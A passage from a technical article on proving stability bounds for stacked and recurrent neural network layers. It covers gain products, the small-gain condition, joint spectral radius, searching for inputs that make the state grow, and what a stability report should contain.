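A certificate for one layer assumes a limit on its inputs, which must come from the layer below. If layer $i$ turns inputs of size at most $U$ into outputs of size at most $g_iU$, the output of a stack is at most $g_1 g_2 \cdots g_L U$. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) uses this one-way structure to prove that a stack of input-to-state stable GRU layers is itself input-to-state stable. Depth therefore does not destroy boundedness, but the bound can become too large to use:

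| Gain per layer | 4 layers | 24 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 9.8 | 97 |
| 2 | 16 | 17 million | $3 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 34.5 | 1.4 million | $8 \times 10^{36}$ | $6 \times 10^{73}$ |

The last row stacks copies of the developer's layer and passes each state on unchanged. Even with a gain of 2, the bound at layer 16 exceeds 65,504, the largest number float16 can hold, so the proof no longer rules out overflow.

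Multiplying the norms of a network's layers tends to overestimate the network's sensitivity considerably, as Tanay, Sootla and colleagues (2020) note in *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing*. For example, one layer might multiply the two entries of a vector by 2 and 0.1, and the next by 0.1 and 2. Each layer has a gain of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they shrink every vector to a fifth of its length.

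Normalisation can make the bound on a run's size grow by addition instead of multiplication. If each block rescales its input to a standard length and produces an output no larger than $B$, the bound rises by $B$ each time a block's output is added to the running total, or by $48B$ after 48 blocks. This doesn't apply to the difference between two runs, where the gains still multiply and normalisation can increase them by magnifying small vectors.

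Some certificates hold only for small disturbances. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) therefore gives each stage a gain and a *margin*, the largest disturbance its certificate covers. If every stage has a gain of 3 and a margin of 1, a disturbance of 0.2 grows to 0.6 after one stage and 1.8 after two. This exceeds the third stage's margin, so the third certificate does not apply.

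Feedback between layers needs a further condition. Take two one-number layers that each keep half their own value and add 0.6 times the other's:

$$x' = 0.5x + 0.6y, \qquad y' = 0.5y + 0.6x .$$

Each layer is stable alone, but when $x$ and $y$ are equal, both grow by 10 per cent per step. The *small-gain condition* detects the problem. Each layer turns an input of size 1 from the other into a state of at most $0.6/(1-0.5) = 1.2$, and the loop is guaranteed to be stable only if the product of the gains is below 1. Here it is 1.44. When the product $g_1g_2$ is below 1, an outside input of size $U$ to the first layer keeps that layer's output within

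$$\frac{g_1}{1-g_1g_2}\,U .$$

With $g_1 = 2$, the bound is $10U$ for $g_2 = 0.4$ and $20U$ for $g_2 = 0.45$, and there is no bound at $g_2 = 0.5$. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) applies such rules repeatedly, from the smallest parts of a system up to the whole.

Failing the condition does not prove instability. If we change the second $+0.6$ to $-0.6$, the gains stay the same, but the state rotates and shrinks by a factor of 0.78 per step.

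A language model that reads its own output is a milder case because its next token always comes from the same vocabulary. The limit on the first layer's input therefore still holds, and the size bound needs no small-gain condition. A certificate for one layer does not cover the other layers, and Zubić and Scaramuzza state this limitation for their Mamba criterion.

### Search for an input that breaks the claim

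Any repeated pattern of inputs gives a lower bound on the JSR, so it also tests the supplied rate. Alternating the golden-ratio modes gives 0.9708, which is consistent with the supplied rate of 0.971. If the developer had claimed 0.97, this product would have refuted it.

It is worth running this test even when every single matrix looks safe. *KDA+* (2026) describes a recurrent layer called GDN-2, in which no transition matrix has an eigenvalue above 1 in size, although the state can explode on long inputs. The layer reads the state in one direction and erases it in another. Two small matrices show how this can happen:

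$$E_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 1.1 & 1\end{pmatrix} .$$

The matrices $E_1$ and $E_2$ each clear one entry of the state but add 1.1 times that entry to the other. Both have eigenvalues 0 and 1. Applying $E_2$ and then $E_1$ takes $(1,0)$ to $(0,1.1)$ and then to $(1.21,0)$. After 100 alternating tokens, the state is nearly 14,000 times as large.

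For a real layer, the search has four steps:

1. Record the transition matrices that different tokens produce.
2. Multiply them along short patterns and keep any pattern whose product has a spectral radius above 1.
3. Write a text that first puts something into the growing direction of the state, then repeats the pattern.
4. Run the deployed model on it, in its normal number format, and record the size of the state.

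The fourth step is needed because a token's matrix often depends on the surrounding text. The matrices should therefore be recorded again during the run.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has over a billion pairs, so a complete search is rarely possible. Tanay and colleagues instead used gradients to adjust a sequence of 81 video frames so that the middle output was as large as possible, then checked whether later outputs kept growing. Ordinary testing had been unreliable. A video denoiser of a type normally trained on at most 10 frames failed on all four of their long test videos, but only after 200 to 1,500 frames.

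If the state leaves the claimed region during the run, the claim is false for that model. The mistake could be in the proof, the translation, the input limits or the arithmetic, and the recorded matrices help locate it. However, a finite run cannot show that the state would grow forever.

If the state stays inside the region, the product still disproves stability under arbitrary switching, but the real network may be stable. The model may be unable to repeat those matrices, as in the ReLU network whose growing mode could act only once. The starting text may also have produced a state with no component in the growing direction, or the run may have been too short.

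A search that finds no growing product doesn't prove stability, because the shortest growing product may be just beyond the search limit. For example, suppose the earlier matrices $A$ and $S$, an addition and a swap, are both multiplied by 0.743. Repeating any pattern of up to three steps then gives a long-run growth factor of at most 0.997 per step, so the state shrinks. Repeating the four-step pattern $A^3S$ gives a factor of 1.0016 per step, so the state grows about fivefold every 1,000 steps.

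No fixed search length is enough for every system. No repeating pattern attains the JSR of the pair from Hare and colleagues, so for any length limit we can rescale those matrices so that every pattern up to that length shrinks while the JSR is above 1. *Spectrum maximizing products are not generically unique* (2023) reports a widespread belief that typical sets of matrices do have a fastest product, which makes short searches worthwhile. But if a search finds no growing pattern, the verdict should remain "unknown".

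### What a report must contain

- **Model version:** the exact weights, the number formats for weights and state, and the software that runs the update.
- **Input set:** the allowed tokens or numerical range, and what enforces it.
- **Region:** the set the state stays in, the norm that defines it, and the allowed starting states.
- **Horizon:** all lengths, or the number of steps the proof covers.
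- **Method:** the switching assumption, the certificate itself, and a script that checks it exactly.
- **Margin:** how far the rate is below 1, and how much room remains in the region after rounding errors.
- **Parts left out:** any layers, normalisation, feedback, memory or tools that the proof does not cover.
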